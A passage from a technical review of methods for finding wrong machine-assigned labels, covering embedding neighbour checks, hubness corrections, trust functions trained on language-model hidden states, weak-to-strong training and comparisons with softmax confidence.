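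| Source of the embedding | CIFAR-10: all neighbours in the same class | CIFAR-10: F1 | CIFAR-100: all neighbours in the same class | CIFAR-100: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels, 18 layers | 36% | 75.4 | 11% | 74.9 |
| ImageNet labels, 34 layers | 48% | 79.5 | 16% | 76.9 |
| ImageNet labels, 50 layers | 46% | 78.4 | 16% | 76.6 |
| CLIP | 64% | 87.5 | 20% | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-10 images, no labels | 69% | 83.3 | 3% | 68.0 |
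| CIFAR-10 images, correct labels | 99% | 98.4 | 0.2% | 60.9 |
| CIFAR-100 images, no labels | 19% | 60.0 | 22% | 74.7 |
| CIFAR-100 images, correct labels | 19% | 60.2 | 89% | 92.9 |

The network trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels was nearly perfect on CIFAR-10 but the worst of all on CIFAR-100. Its training rewarded separating ten classes and ignoring every other difference between images. The network trained on the same images without labels kept more of those differences and did better on CIFAR-100. General embeddings such as CLIP's are therefore a safer default than one specialised for a different set of classes.

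The neighbour check also works when many neighbours come from other classes. With CLIP, only 20% of the CIFAR-100 images had all ten neighbours from their own class, but the F1 was still 79.2, because the right class only has to be the most common one among the neighbours.

Using more neighbours averages out wrong labels but is more likely to include items from other classes. For two classes, Zhu and colleagues derived a lower bound on how often the neighbours' vote is right. Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong and 80% of the items share a class with all of their five nearest neighbours. Going from five neighbours to 20 improves the bound only if at least 53% of the items share a class with all 20.

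### Embeddings from the classifier itself

An embedding that fits the task can still be a poor check on a classifier if it comes from that classifier. The retrained classifier gave "chicken" a probability of 0.996 for the farmyard dog. Its final layer only computes weighted sums of the embedding, so the dog's embedding must already resemble those of chickens, and its neighbours will mostly be labelled "chicken" too.

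*Neural collapse* is the extreme case. When a network trains for a long time on balanced classes, the embeddings of each class shrink towards a single point, and the final layer's weights for that class line up with it. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) proves this for a simplified network that can place each training example anywhere within a size limit. In that state, for any input and any two classes j and k,

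(distance to centroid j)² − (distance to centroid k)² = 2C × (logit of k − logit of j)

where C is a positive constant. The nearest centroid always belongs to the class that the classifier predicts, and the gap between the squared distances is just the gap between the logits in other units. Comparing centroids in this embedding can't reveal a wrong label.

Zhu and colleagues measured what a separate embedding adds by running the same vote twice on the same mislabelled images. One run used an embedding from a network trained on the images without labels. The other used the logits of a network trained on the faulty labels, as in the *Deep k-NN* method. On CIFAR-10 with crowd workers' errors, the F1 was 82.3 with the label-free embedding and 56.2 with the logits. The label-free embedding also scored 7 to 18 points higher in the other seven settings.

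Part of that gap comes from using logits, which hold less information than a full embedding. In a second experiment, both versions used the same fixed CLIP embedding, and only a final layer was trained on the faulty labels. The average gap was 7 points instead of 14. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different embeddings, but it suggests that much of the harm from faulty labels occurs in the earlier layers.

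A separate embedding doesn't require outside data. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) reports that pretraining a network on the same mislabelled dataset, without using the labels, consistently improved both its accuracy and its ability to find label errors.

Independence is not enough, however. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, used several embeddings to check CLIP's labels on ten image collections. They averaged the embeddings of 16 human-labelled images per class to get a prototype. The reliability score was CLIP's softmax confidence plus the image's cosine similarity to the prototype of the predicted class. These are the AUCs for separating right labels from wrong ones:

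| Score | Average of ten collections | Flowers | Satellite images | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.822 | 0.859 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| with similarity from CLIP's own image embedding | 0.847 | 0.887 | 0.829 | 0.837 |
| with similarity from MoCo v2 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.830 | 0.825 |
| with similarity from DINOv2 | 0.870 | 0.951 | 0.855 | 0.821 |

MoCo v2 and DINOv2 are image networks that were trained without labels and separately from CLIP. MoCo v2 helped no more than CLIP's own embedding did. DINOv2, the more powerful of the two, helped most on average but barely helped on car models, where CLIP's embedding was better.

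CLIP's own embedding could help because the check was not fully circular. CLIP labels an image by comparing it with text, while the check adds new information by comparing it with labelled images. Similarity alone, measured with DINOv2, had an average AUC of 0.772, lower than that of softmax confidence. Like the centroid distance in the *ShiftGuard* experiment, it doesn't account for how close the image is to the other classes.

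Dong and colleagues also tested a version of the farmyard problem, using bird photographs in which the background correlates with the type of bird in the training set. With prototypes from the test photographs, DINOv2 raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.798. Prototypes from the biased training photographs also raised it, but by less.

Training an embedding on the data can make it fit better but also make it less independent of the labels it is used to check. Zhu and colleagues filtered Clothing1M, a million photographs of clothes with unreliable labels, and trained a classifier on the rest. Its best accuracy was 70.3% without filtering and 72.4% after filtering with an ImageNet embedding. Accuracy rose to 73.6% when the ImageNet network was first trained for one pass on the unreliable labels. One pass was probably enough for it to learn about clothes without memorising many errors.

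### Rare classes in an embedding

Minority items can fail a neighbour check even in a good embedding because majority items outnumber them. In the earlier 99:1 example, only 17% of the items with 20-to-1 evidence for the minority class belonged to it. If such items lie together, a minority item there has about three neighbours of its own class out of 20. If only eight items in a two-class pool belong to the minority, each has at most seven minority neighbours however good the embedding is, so a majority vote among 20 rejects all eight. The cut statistic's correction for class share offsets this, and using fewer neighbours also helps.

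Centroids don't depend on how many items are nearby, but a rare class's centroid is an average of few examples. Suppose an embedding has 512 numbers that vary independently within each class, each with a variance of 1, and the true centroids of a rare and a common class are 10 apart. The classes barely overlap, so a boundary halfway between the centroids would misplace fewer than one item in a million.

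Now estimate the centroids from five rare examples and 500 common ones. The average of n examples misses the true centroid by a squared distance of about 512/n, which is 102 for the rare class and 1 for the common class. A rare item's expected squared distances are then:

- to its own centroid: 512 + 102 = 614
- to the common centroid: 512 + 100 + 1 = 613

About half of the rare items end up closer to the wrong centroid. Subtracting 512/n from each squared distance removes the bias and brings the error rate well below 1%. Real embeddings vary in far fewer independent directions, so the bias is usually smaller, but it always puts the class with fewer examples at a disadvantage.

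DASO, a semi-supervised method described in *CLAF* (2023), computes its prototypes from a store of recent embeddings, with the same number for every class. Rare classes fill their share with older embeddings, which keeps their prototypes more stable, but several embeddings of the same few images don't add the variety that new images would.

Imbalanced training can also damage the embedding. The layer-peeled paper analyses a network with several equally large majority classes and several equally small minority classes. As the ratio of majority to minority class size grows, the final layer's weight vectors for the minority classes turn towards one another. In the numerical solutions, they become identical at a finite ratio, and the network then gives every minority class the same probability whatever the input. The paper calls this *minority collapse*. It happens at a lower ratio when there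 are fewer minority classes or when the limits on the size of the weights and embeddings are tighter. The paper proves the collapse only in the limit of an infinite ratio, but reports that it also harms real networks.

Once the minority classes have identical weight vectors, keeping those classes apart no longer lowers the training loss, so their centroids should merge too. A distance check could still separate minority items from majority items, but not one minority class from another.

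Researchers disagree about how much milder imbalance harms embeddings. *Rethinking Re-Sampling in Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) found that biased pseudo-labels harmed the final layer but not the layers that produce the embedding, and that rebalancing the training data made the embedding worse. Tian and colleagues argue that imbalance does bias the embedding, and their method trains an extra classifier to correct it. Their direct evidence is weak support for a general claim, since it consists of heat maps showing which regions the network uses in two example images. If the first result holds, distances in an imbalanced classifier's embedding may be more reliable than its confidence for minority classes, as long as the imbalance is not extreme enough to cause collapse.

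### Many dimensions, similar distances

Distances become more alike as an embedding gains dimensions. If an embedding consists of d independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, two random points are about √(2d) apart, and the spread around that value stays close to 1 however large d is. BERT's embeddings have 768 numbers, so the typical distance would be about 39. Among 10,000 such points, the nearest to a given point would be about 36 away and the farthest about 43, so the cut statistic's distance weights would range only from 0.027 to 0.023.

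Small differences in position now determine which points are neighbours. In the same example, a point among the 2% closest to the centre of the data is on average about 1 unit closer to the other points than a typical point is. This difference is as large as the whole spread of distances, so the point appears in very many lists of nearest neighbours. Such points are called hubs, and points that appear in no list are called antihubs.

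Hubs are common in real embeddings, even though the numbers in an embedding aren't independent. *GICDM* (2026) found hubs in all five of the image and music encoders it tested. They were mildest in DINOv2 embeddings of ImageNet. Even there, the top 1% of images appeared in other images' lists of five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as the average image, and 10% of images appeared in none of the lists. If neighbours were random, fewer than 1% would be absent from every list.

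A wrong label on a hub does more harm than one on an ordinary item because it counts toward the score of every item that has the hub as a neighbour. *NeighborRetr* (2025) separates a hub's good appearances in neighbour lists, where the two items share a class, from its bad ones. A hub with only good appearances does not harm a selector.

Hubs can also distort their own scores. In their formal definition of the cut statistic, Lang and colleagues connect two items if either is among the other's nearest neighbours, so a hub may have hundreds of connections. At a given rate of agreement, the magnitude of Z grows with the square root of that number. If each label covers half the pool, a hub with 500 equally weighted connections and 80% agreement gets a Z of −13.4, while an ordinary item whose 20 connections all agree gets −4.5. The published code avoids this by counting only each item's own neighbours,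 and Lang and colleagues report that the change made no difference to their results.

### Reducing hubs

Scaling every embedding to the same length puts all points on a sphere, where no point is closer to the centre than any other if the points are spread evenly. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, tested the effect of this scaling on artificial data drawn from a normal distribution. They counted how many nearest-neighbour lists each point appears in and measured the skewness of those counts, which is high when a few points appear in very many lists. As they added dimensions, the skewness rose from about 0 to 11.6 without scaling and to only 0.4 with it.

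Real embeddings are not spread evenly. Nielsen and Hansen trained 540 text models, and those that normalised embedding length had only slightly fewer hubs. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) proves that hubs can persist under cosine distance, which ignores length. If most embeddings point in roughly similar directions, an embedding near the average direction is still close to all of them.

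Nielsen and Hansen got better results from two further steps. They first replaced the values in each dimension with bell-curve values in the same order, and then scaled the lengths. After that they applied *mutual proximity*, which replaces a distance with the probability that two points are each other's nearest neighbours, judged by how far each usually is from other points. They measured the effect on four pretrained text models by classifying texts from their nearest neighbours:

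| Text collection | Skewness before | Skewness after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 6.6 to 11.5 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 29.5% to 32.4% | 27.2% to 30.0% |
| Yahoo Answers | 2.0 to 2.1 | 1.8 to 1.9 | 25.1% to 27.1% | 25.0% to 26.9% |

The correction helped on 20 Newsgroups, where hubs were a serious problem, but made little difference on Yahoo Answers, which the models had already been trained on. On the models that Nielsen and Hansen trained themselves, it reduced the error whenever the skewness was above 3.

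Some of the worst hubs in 20 Newsgroups were texts that were empty or contained only spaces. Of 268 such texts, ten appeared in more than 100 lists of ten nearest neighbours. Mutual proximity alone left those ten as hubs. The full procedure brought every empty text down to between 4 and 17 lists, though deleting the empty texts first would be simpler.

Local scaling judges each similarity relative to how similar the two items usually are to their closest neighbours. *MINER* (2026) uses a version of it to search for images that match a text:

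corrected similarity = 2 × similarity − a − b

Here a is the text's average similarity to its ten closest images, and b is the image's average similarity to its ten closest texts. Suppose a hub image has a similarity of 0.70 and a b of 0.68, while an ordinary image has a similarity of 0.65 and a b of 0.50. The corrected values are 0.72 − a and 0.80 − a, so the ordinary image now ranks first. Results were nearly the same with 5, 10 or 20 neighbours in the averages, and about one point worse with only one. These results come from search experiments, so they show that the correction is robust but not how much it would improve label selection.

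These corrections can also hurt. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024) applied mutual proximity to embeddings of words that describe piano performances. The correction reduced hubs in nearly every model, but precision fell among the very closest neighbours, which a selector that uses few neighbours relies on.

The evidence for simply reducing the number of dimensions is weaker. *GICDM* found that hubs increase with dimension in artificial data, which suggests that fewer dimensions would help. But in tests by Jiang and colleagues, compressing image embeddings to 20 dimensions did not fix the trust score's poor performance. If an embedding varies mainly in a few dozen directions, removing the others changes its distances very little.

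### Checking an embedding before using it

A few hundred human-labelled items from the pool can show whether an embedding works before anyone selects labels with it. An item's vote is correct if the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the machine-labelled pool is its true class. The share of correct votes in each class is the λ in Shubham and colleagues' formula for predicting how many errors the selector will remove.

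Checking the neighbours' true classes instead would need human labels for the neighbours too. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, that measure mostly ranked the embeddings correctly, but it overrated those trained without labels on the same images. On CIFAR-10 it ranked the label-free embedding above CLIP, although CLIP found more of the errors. With only a few hundred labelled items, the nearest labelled neighbours are also far away, so the measure underestimates how good each embedding is, though it is still useful for comparing them.

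The same sample can test independence. Suppose 100 of 500 sampled machine labels are wrong. If a neighbour check in the classifier's own embedding rejects 15 of the 100 and the same check in a separate embedding rejects 60, the separate embedding is the better choice, provided that its check doesn't reject many more of the 400 right labels.

One can find hubs without human labels by counting how often each item appears in the others' neighbour lists, for example with the free package *scikit-hubness* (2019), and reading the items with the highest counts. A skewness well above 3 in these counts suggests that a correction is worth trying.

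Rare classes are the hardest to check. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, studied the related problem of setting a separate cutoff for each class in a method that outputs a short list of possible labels. With fewer than about 35 test examples per class, they could not demonstrate an improvement for the worst-served class, even when they chose cutoffs using the test labels. In two large collections of plant and wildlife photographs, the median class had three held-out examples in one collection and two in the other. A random sample would need about 3,500 items to include 35 from a class that makes up 1% of the pool. Sampling items that the classifier assigns to the rare class requires checking fewer items, but it misses rare items that the classifier gave a majority label, which are often the most important ones for the selector to catch.

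## Predicting correctness from a model's hidden state

Confidence uses only a classifier's output, and distance scores apply a fixed formula to its embeddings. A third approach learns the formula by training a small network to predict, from the labelling model's internal activations, whether a label is correct. The training examples are items that people have already labelled, so each machine label can be marked right or wrong. The trained network then scores labels that nobody has checked.

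The activations can hold information that doesn't affect the softmax confidence. Suppose the third number in a photograph's embedding is high when the photograph is blurred, and the final layer gives that number the same weight for cat, chicken and dog. The number then shifts all three logits equally, so the confidence doesn't change. If the classifier makes more mistakes on blurred photographs, a predictor trained on the embeddings can learn to give their labels lower scores.

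A learned predictor uses outside information from the human labels it trains on, unlike a neighbour check in the classifier's own embedding. But it only learns to detect the kinds of error that those examples contain. If none of them shows a dog in a farmyard, the predictor hasn't been trained to give the label "chicken" a low score for such an image.

### Weak-to-strong training

Most research on these predictors uses language models and a set-up called weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2023 to imitate a future problem, in which people have to supervise AI systems that are better at a task than they are. The experiment has three steps:

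1. Train a small model, the teacher, on true labels.
2. Let the teacher label new questions, and train a larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on the true labels for the same questions, to find out how well it could have done.

The usual measure is the share of the gap that the student closes between the teacher's accuracy and the larger model's best result. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as the teacher on science questions. The teacher was 64.7% accurate. A student with 14 billion parameters reached 77.9% when trained on the teacher's labels and 93.4% when trained on true labels, so the teacher's labels closed 13.2 points of the 28.7-point gap, or 46%.

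A student can outperform its teacher because it has already learned much of the task from the text it was pretrained on. It can also copy the teacher's mistakes and do worse than the teacher. In one experiment in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024), the teacher answered 79.0% of a set of ethics questions correctly, and a newer, slightly larger student trained on its labels answered 60.5% correctly.

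### Filtering by the teacher's consistency

Guo and Yang's remedy, uncertainty filtering, uses only the teacher's answers and needs no true labels. They ask the teacher each question several times, reordering the answer options or, for mathematics, having another language model reword the question. They then compute the entropy of the answers. If five versions of a question produce the answers 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%, the entropy is 1.05. Five identical answers would give zero. The student trains on the half of the questions with the lowest entropy.

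The experiments covered four datasets with four pairs of teacher and student. Filtering beat training on all the labels in 14 of the 16 cases, and on the ethics questions it raised the student's accuracy from 60.5% to 80.9%. It tied once and lost once, on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, where a student's accuracy fell from 50.9% to 45.8%. Every rewording counts as a training example, so the filtered students had more data than the baseline. With equal amounts of data, filtering still did better in 14 of the 16 cases.

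Strict filtering removes hard questions, much as the confidence cutoff removed mixed clouds from the sky photographs. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a teacher answer each mathematics question ten times and kept the questions on which enough of the answers agreed. A stricter cutoff made the labels more accurate, but it also lowered the average difficulty from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale and cut the share of counting and probability questions from 10.8% to 4.3%. Beyond a certain cutoff, the student trained on the remaining questions got worse.

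To solve this, they have the improved student answer the questions that the filter discarded. They add its most consistent answers to the first set and train a fresh copy of the larger model on the combined set. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a 70-billion-parameter student scored 75.2% with all the teacher's labels, 80.3% after filtering and 81.5% after the second stage. A student from another model family scored 62.4%, 71.1% and 72.9% under the same three conditions.

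### How a trust function works

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, replace these output-based signals with a learned predictor, which they call a neural trust function:

1. Run the teacher on a source dataset that has true labels, and mark each of its answers right or wrong.
2. For each answer, save the teacher's hidden state at the final token. A token is a word or part of a word, and its hidden state is the list of numbers that represents it at a given layer. They use the last layer, where the smallest teacher has 1,024 numbers per token.
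3. Train a small network of four to eight layers to predict the mark from the hidden state. Its output, the trust score, lies between 0 and 1.
4. Run the teacher on the unlabelled target dataset, score its answers, and train the student on those with the highest scores.

The teacher computes its hidden states anyway while it labels the target data, so scoring adds very little computation.

They tested the choice of hidden state on chess puzzles, in which the teacher has to name the best move. The score's AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.956 with the state at the answer's final token, 0.770 with the average over all the answer's tokens, and 0.744 with the state at the question's last token. The model computes the question's last state before it writes an answer, so a predictor that uses it can estimate how hard the puzzle is but can't check the move. Later layers worked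 better than earlier ones, with an AUC of 0.765 for the first layer.

The information that predicts correctness seems to lie in relatively few directions. On a different set of test puzzles, compressing the hidden state from 1,024 numbers to 16 lowered the AUC only from 0.91 to 0.87, and compressing it to 256 raised it slightly, to 0.93.

The number of labelled examples matters more. The AUC rose from 0.76 with 100 examples to 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. A project that can afford only a few hundred human labels would get a fairly weak predictor, unless it can use labels from a similar public dataset.

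### Results on multiple-choice questions

Uzunoğlu and colleagues mainly intend trust functions for borrowing labels. They trained the functions on MMLU and applied them to five other sets of multiple-choice questions. These were an easy and a hard set of school science questions from ARC, the science sets OpenBookQA and SciQ, and SocialIQA, which covers everyday social situations. Every selection method kept the same number of labels. The table shows average accuracy over the five sets for the largest student in each of two model families, OLMo2 and Qwen3. The OLMo2 student's teacher had an accuracy of 43.1%, and the Qwen3 student's teacher had 52.6%.

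| What the student trained on | OLMo2, 13 billion parameters | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Randomly chosen teacher labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Labels with the highest confidence | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| The same, with five worked examples in the teacher's prompt | 77.9% | 86.5% |
| Labels with the highest trust scores | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| True labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

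The trust function came within 0.3 points of true labels in both families. It beat confidence by 5.8 points for the OLMo2 student and 1.4 points for the Qwen3 student.

About four fifths of the OLMo2 lead comes from OpenBookQA. On that set the student scored 65.4% before any training, 54.2% after training on random teacher labels, 55.4% after training on confident ones, and 78.8% with the trust function. Over the other four sets the average lead is 1.4 points, the same as in the Qwen3 family.

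The trust function may also have had an unfair advantage on OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets, because its training data may have included questions from them. It trained on about 100,000 MMLU questions, about the size of MMLU's auxiliary training set (99,842 questions in TensorFlow's *hendrycks_test*). The dataset card from CAIS, the Center for AI Safety, names ARC and OpenBookQA among that set's sources, and ncoop57's *mmmlu*, a public copy of the data, includes files for both. Uzunoğlu and colleagues don't mention removing any overlap.

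If the overlap existed, the trust function had already learned whether the teacher answered many of the target questions correctly. That fits its AUC, which was between 0.996 and 1.000 on the ARC sets and OpenBookQA, and between 0.69 and 0.85 on SciQ and SocialIQA.

SciQ and SocialIQA are therefore the fairer test. With eight students on each, the trust function beat plain confidence in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by an average of 1.0 point. Against confidence with five worked examples in the prompt, it won 11 of the 16, and its average lead shrank to 0.2 points. Those five examples take much less work to produce than 100,000 labelled questions.

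### Choosing how many labels to keep

In the multiple-choice experiments, each selection method kept as many labels as the teacher got right, up to 2,000. This treats the methods equally, but a real project wouldn't know the number, because counting the correct labels requires the true labels of the target data.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried a procedure that a project could use. Like the threshold-based auto-labelling described earlier, it sets the cutoff by adding a safety margin to the error measured on a labelled sample:

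upper limit = measured error + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Here n is the number of sampled items above the cutoff and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. With 3,000 labelled chess puzzles, a 10% error target and δ = 0.1, the method kept 16% of the pool, and the true error stayed below 10%. About 470 of the sampled puzzles scored above the cutoff, so the safety margin was 4.9 points and the measured error therefore had to be about 5% or less.

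The formula's guarantee covers one cutoff fixed in advance, but the procedure tests thousands and picks the most convenient. After a correction for 3,000 cutoffs, the lowest limit was 15%, so no cutoff met the target. Testing only about 100 cutoffs makes the correction smaller, and choosing the cutoff on one half of the sample and checking it on the other makes the correction unnecessary.

### Mathematics and chess

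For mathematics, the trust function was trained on the problem collection MATH and then scored a teacher's answers to harder, olympiad-style problems. The students learned from the selected answers by reinforcement learning and were tested on problems from AIME, an American competition. A student with 4 billion parameters scored 10.9% before training, 19.6% after training with randomly chosen answers, 20.7% with confident ones, 22.0% with those selected by the trust function and 22.9% with true labels. Across four pairs of teacher and student, the trust function outperformed selection by confidence by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points.

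A much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, can do the same job from the text alone. Its developers trained it to grade mathematical answers, and it chose better training data than the trust function for this student (23.3%) and slightly worse data for another (27.5% against 27.9%).

In one test with models from two other families, training on the teacher's most confident answers made the student worse. The student, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, solved 45.8% of a set of MATH problems before training and 41.3% afterward. It solved 51.1% when trained with the trust function instead, and 51.7% when trained with true labels.

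On chess puzzles, the trust function was trained on labelled puzzles from the same collection as the pool, so it didn't have to transfer to new data. The largest Qwen3 student solved 38.1% of the test puzzles after training on random teacher labels, 37.5% after training on confident ones, 44.1% after training on labels picked by the trust function, and 39.9% after training on true labels.

The trust function could beat true labels because the student with true labels trained on different puzzles. To separate the effect of the puzzles from that of the labels, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles and replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, which changed 4.7% of the labels. Accuracy fell from 44.1% to 43.6%, so most of the benefit came from which puzzles the student saw. The selected puzzles were easier than average, but that doesn't explain the gain at this size,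 because random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty gave 35.9% accuracy, less than ordinary random ones.

In the OLMo2 family, training on selected labels worked much worse than training on true labels. The largest student scored 41.5% with the trust function, 40.7% with confidence and 54.5% with true labels. Since 93% of the labels the trust function selected were right, label errors probably explain only a small part of the 13-point gap. A more likely reason is that the student never trained on the puzzles its teacher couldn't solve.

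Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used each trained student as the teacher for the next larger one, going from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The last student solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest teacher and 39.1% for a chain with no selection. Errors can build up in such a chain, as in self-training, but here the selector learns from official solutions, which the puzzle collection is large enough to supply at every step.

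### Changing the task

A trust function has to be trained on the kind of task it will be used on. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained one on chess and tested it on multiple-choice questions, its AUC was 0.56, hardly better than chance. They also trained a general-purpose version on about a million of the teacher's next-word predictions, but it didn't work reliably on any task.

Changing only the dataset did not seem to reduce accuracy. The average AUC on the five multiple-choice sets was 0.82 when each had its own trust function and 0.92 when a single function trained on MMLU was used for all five. The paper attributes the increase to MMLU's size. Overlap between MMLU and the five sets could also explain it, since the MMLU-trained function averaged only 0.81 on SciQ and SocialIQA with the same Qwen3 teacher.

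### Predicting what the student already knows

Lang, Huang and Li attach the predictor to the student instead of the teacher. It estimates the probability that the student already knows the answer to a question, and it learns this from ARC questions with true labels. When the estimate is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the teacher's label, after an adjustment that uses a graph of embeddings, a relative of the neighbour checks described earlier:

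new label = 0.9 × teacher's label + 0.1 × weighted average of the labels in the batch

The labels are probabilities that a proposed answer is right. Each label is adjusted using an average over similar questions, which gives more weight to questions with more similar embeddings. If the teacher gives 0.60 and similar questions average 0.10, the new label is 0.55. The adjustment can move a label across 0.5 only if the label started between about 0.44 and 0.56, so it mostly softens labels and rarely corrects them.

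These are the accuracies of a 14-billion-parameter student with a 1.8-billion-parameter teacher. SciQ has science questions, BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA has questions that need common sense.

| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the teacher's labels | 88.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| with the predictor trained alongside but not used | 90.0% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
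| with smoothing only | 89.9% | 82.3% | 81.4% |
| with the predictor choosing the labels | 90.2% | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| with both | 90.6% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| True labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

The full method gained about 2.5 points on each dataset. Much of this gain came from training the student on the extra ARC questions without using the predictor's output (second row). Using that output and the smoothing added the remaining 0.6 to 1.6 points.

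This predictor's performance also depends on the task. After training on ARC, its AUC was 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.80 on BoolQ and CosmosQA, but 0.64 on a harder test of common sense. On GSM8K it was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and training on GSM8K itself raised it only to 0.69.

### The directions of right and wrong answers

A learned predictor can also consist of just two average directions. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a predictor to train a language model on mathematics problems when only 10% of them have known answers. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and on unlabelled problems the most common final answer serves as the pseudo-label.

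For every solution, the method takes the hidden state at the last token and scales it to length 1, which leaves only its direction. It then fits two distributions to the labelled problems, one for right solutions and one for wrong ones. Each is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is like a bell curve for directions, with a mean direction and a number for how tightly directions cluster around it. This resembles comparing an example with class prototypes, but the classes are "right" and "wrong" instead of "chicken" and "dog".

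Suppose five of the eight solutions to an unlabelled problem end in 12 and three end in other numbers. The method measures how much better each solution fits the "right" distribution than the "wrong" one. It adds up the results for the five, subtracts those for the three, and divides by eight. The score is high when the majority look like right solutions and the minority look like wrong ones. As in FINE, the method then fits two bell curves to the scores to separate the reliable pseudo-labels from the rest.

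*GeoMin* kept 88.5% of the correct pseudo-labels, and 89.5% of those it kept were correct. An earlier method, TraPO, accepts a problem only if the model's success on it improves in step with its success on the labelled problems. TraPO kept 12.3% of the correct pseudo-labels, and 81.8% of those it kept were correct.

The difference in the final models was smaller. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 47.9% on six mathematics tests when trained with *GeoMin*, 43.8% with TraPO and 46.7% with true answers for every problem. *GeoMin* still reached 46.2% without the unlabelled problems, so most of its lead over TraPO came from how it trains on the labelled 10%, where it gives extra weight to problems whose right and wrong solutions are hard to tell apart.

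That labelled stage also makes the selection possible. In the original model, the hidden states for right and wrong solutions pointed in much the same directions, and they separated only as the model trained on the labelled problems. Skipping this stage and using the unlabelled problems from the start lowered final accuracy by 3.7 points.

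## Side-by-side tests of confidence and its alternatives

Most of the results so far come from papers that proposed one of the methods they tested. Other researchers have compared many scores on the same data, in two kinds of test. In error detection, a trained classifier labels new data, and each score is used to separate the classifier's correct labels from its wrong ones. In label cleaning, a dataset already has labels from people, rules or the web, and each method is used to find the wrong ones. Softmax confidence is hard to beat at error detection, but label cleaning has no clear winner.

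### Risk-coverage curves

Many error-detection studies draw a risk-coverage curve. Risk is the error rate among the kept labels, or 1 minus precision. The studies add labels one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and calculate the risk after each step. The average of these error rates is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better.

AURC punishes errors near the top of the list, because a wrong label there counts in every later step. Rabanser and Papernot mention a newer measure, AUGRC, that corrects this tilt towards low coverage. It multiplies the risk by the coverage, which gives the share of the whole pool that is both kept and wrong. Suppose a classifier labels ten items and gets two wrong:

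| Positions of the wrong labels | AUC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9th and 10th (perfect order) | 1.00 | 0.031 | 0.03 |
| 5th and 6th | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.11 |
| 1st and 10th | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |

AUC and AUGRC are the same for the last two orders, but AURC is twice as high when the top label is wrong. This difference matters if a project will keep only a small share of the pool rather than most of it.

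AURC also falls when the classifier makes fewer mistakes, even if the score ranks them no better. So some studies subtract the AURC of a perfect ranking and report the difference, called excess AURC.

### Softmax confidence as the baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed softmax confidence as the score that later methods should have to beat. They measured it on images, text and speech. Some of the error-detection results were:

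| Task | Error rate | AUC | Average confidence in the wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.7% | 0.97 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 11.9% | 0.82 | 74% |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.7% | 0.96 | 71% |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.6% | 0.89 | 69% |

The classifiers were far too confident in their wrong labels, but they were usually even more confident in their right ones, so confidence ranked the labels well. Hendrycks and Gimpel expected later work to beat this baseline, and one method of their own did so on some tasks.

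Six years later, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* compared newer scores with softmax confidence on six image collections, covering colon tissue, kidney cells, organs in CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinas. The main comparison used AUC and five training runs per classifier. Every score did clearly better than chance on every collection, but none beat softmax confidence consistently. The results were the same with two other network designs.

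The trust score did well on some collections and badly on the kidney cells and chest X-rays. A two-dimensional map of the embeddings showed more overlap between classes in those two, and overlap would be expected to hurt a score based on distances between classes. Averaging several networks made the labels more accurate on all six collections but did not consistently improve the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot found a larger benefit from averaging, but their measure reflects a method's effect on the whole selective classifier and they used different images, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

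### Tests across realistic failures

A classifier can also fail because the new data differ from its training data. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) used AURC to compare twelve scores on a convolutional network and nine on a Vision Transformer. The images were wildlife-camera pictures, tissue slides, photographs and house numbers. Some test sets came from the same source as the training data, and others contained corrupted images, new kinds of object within a known category, or objects from none of the classes.

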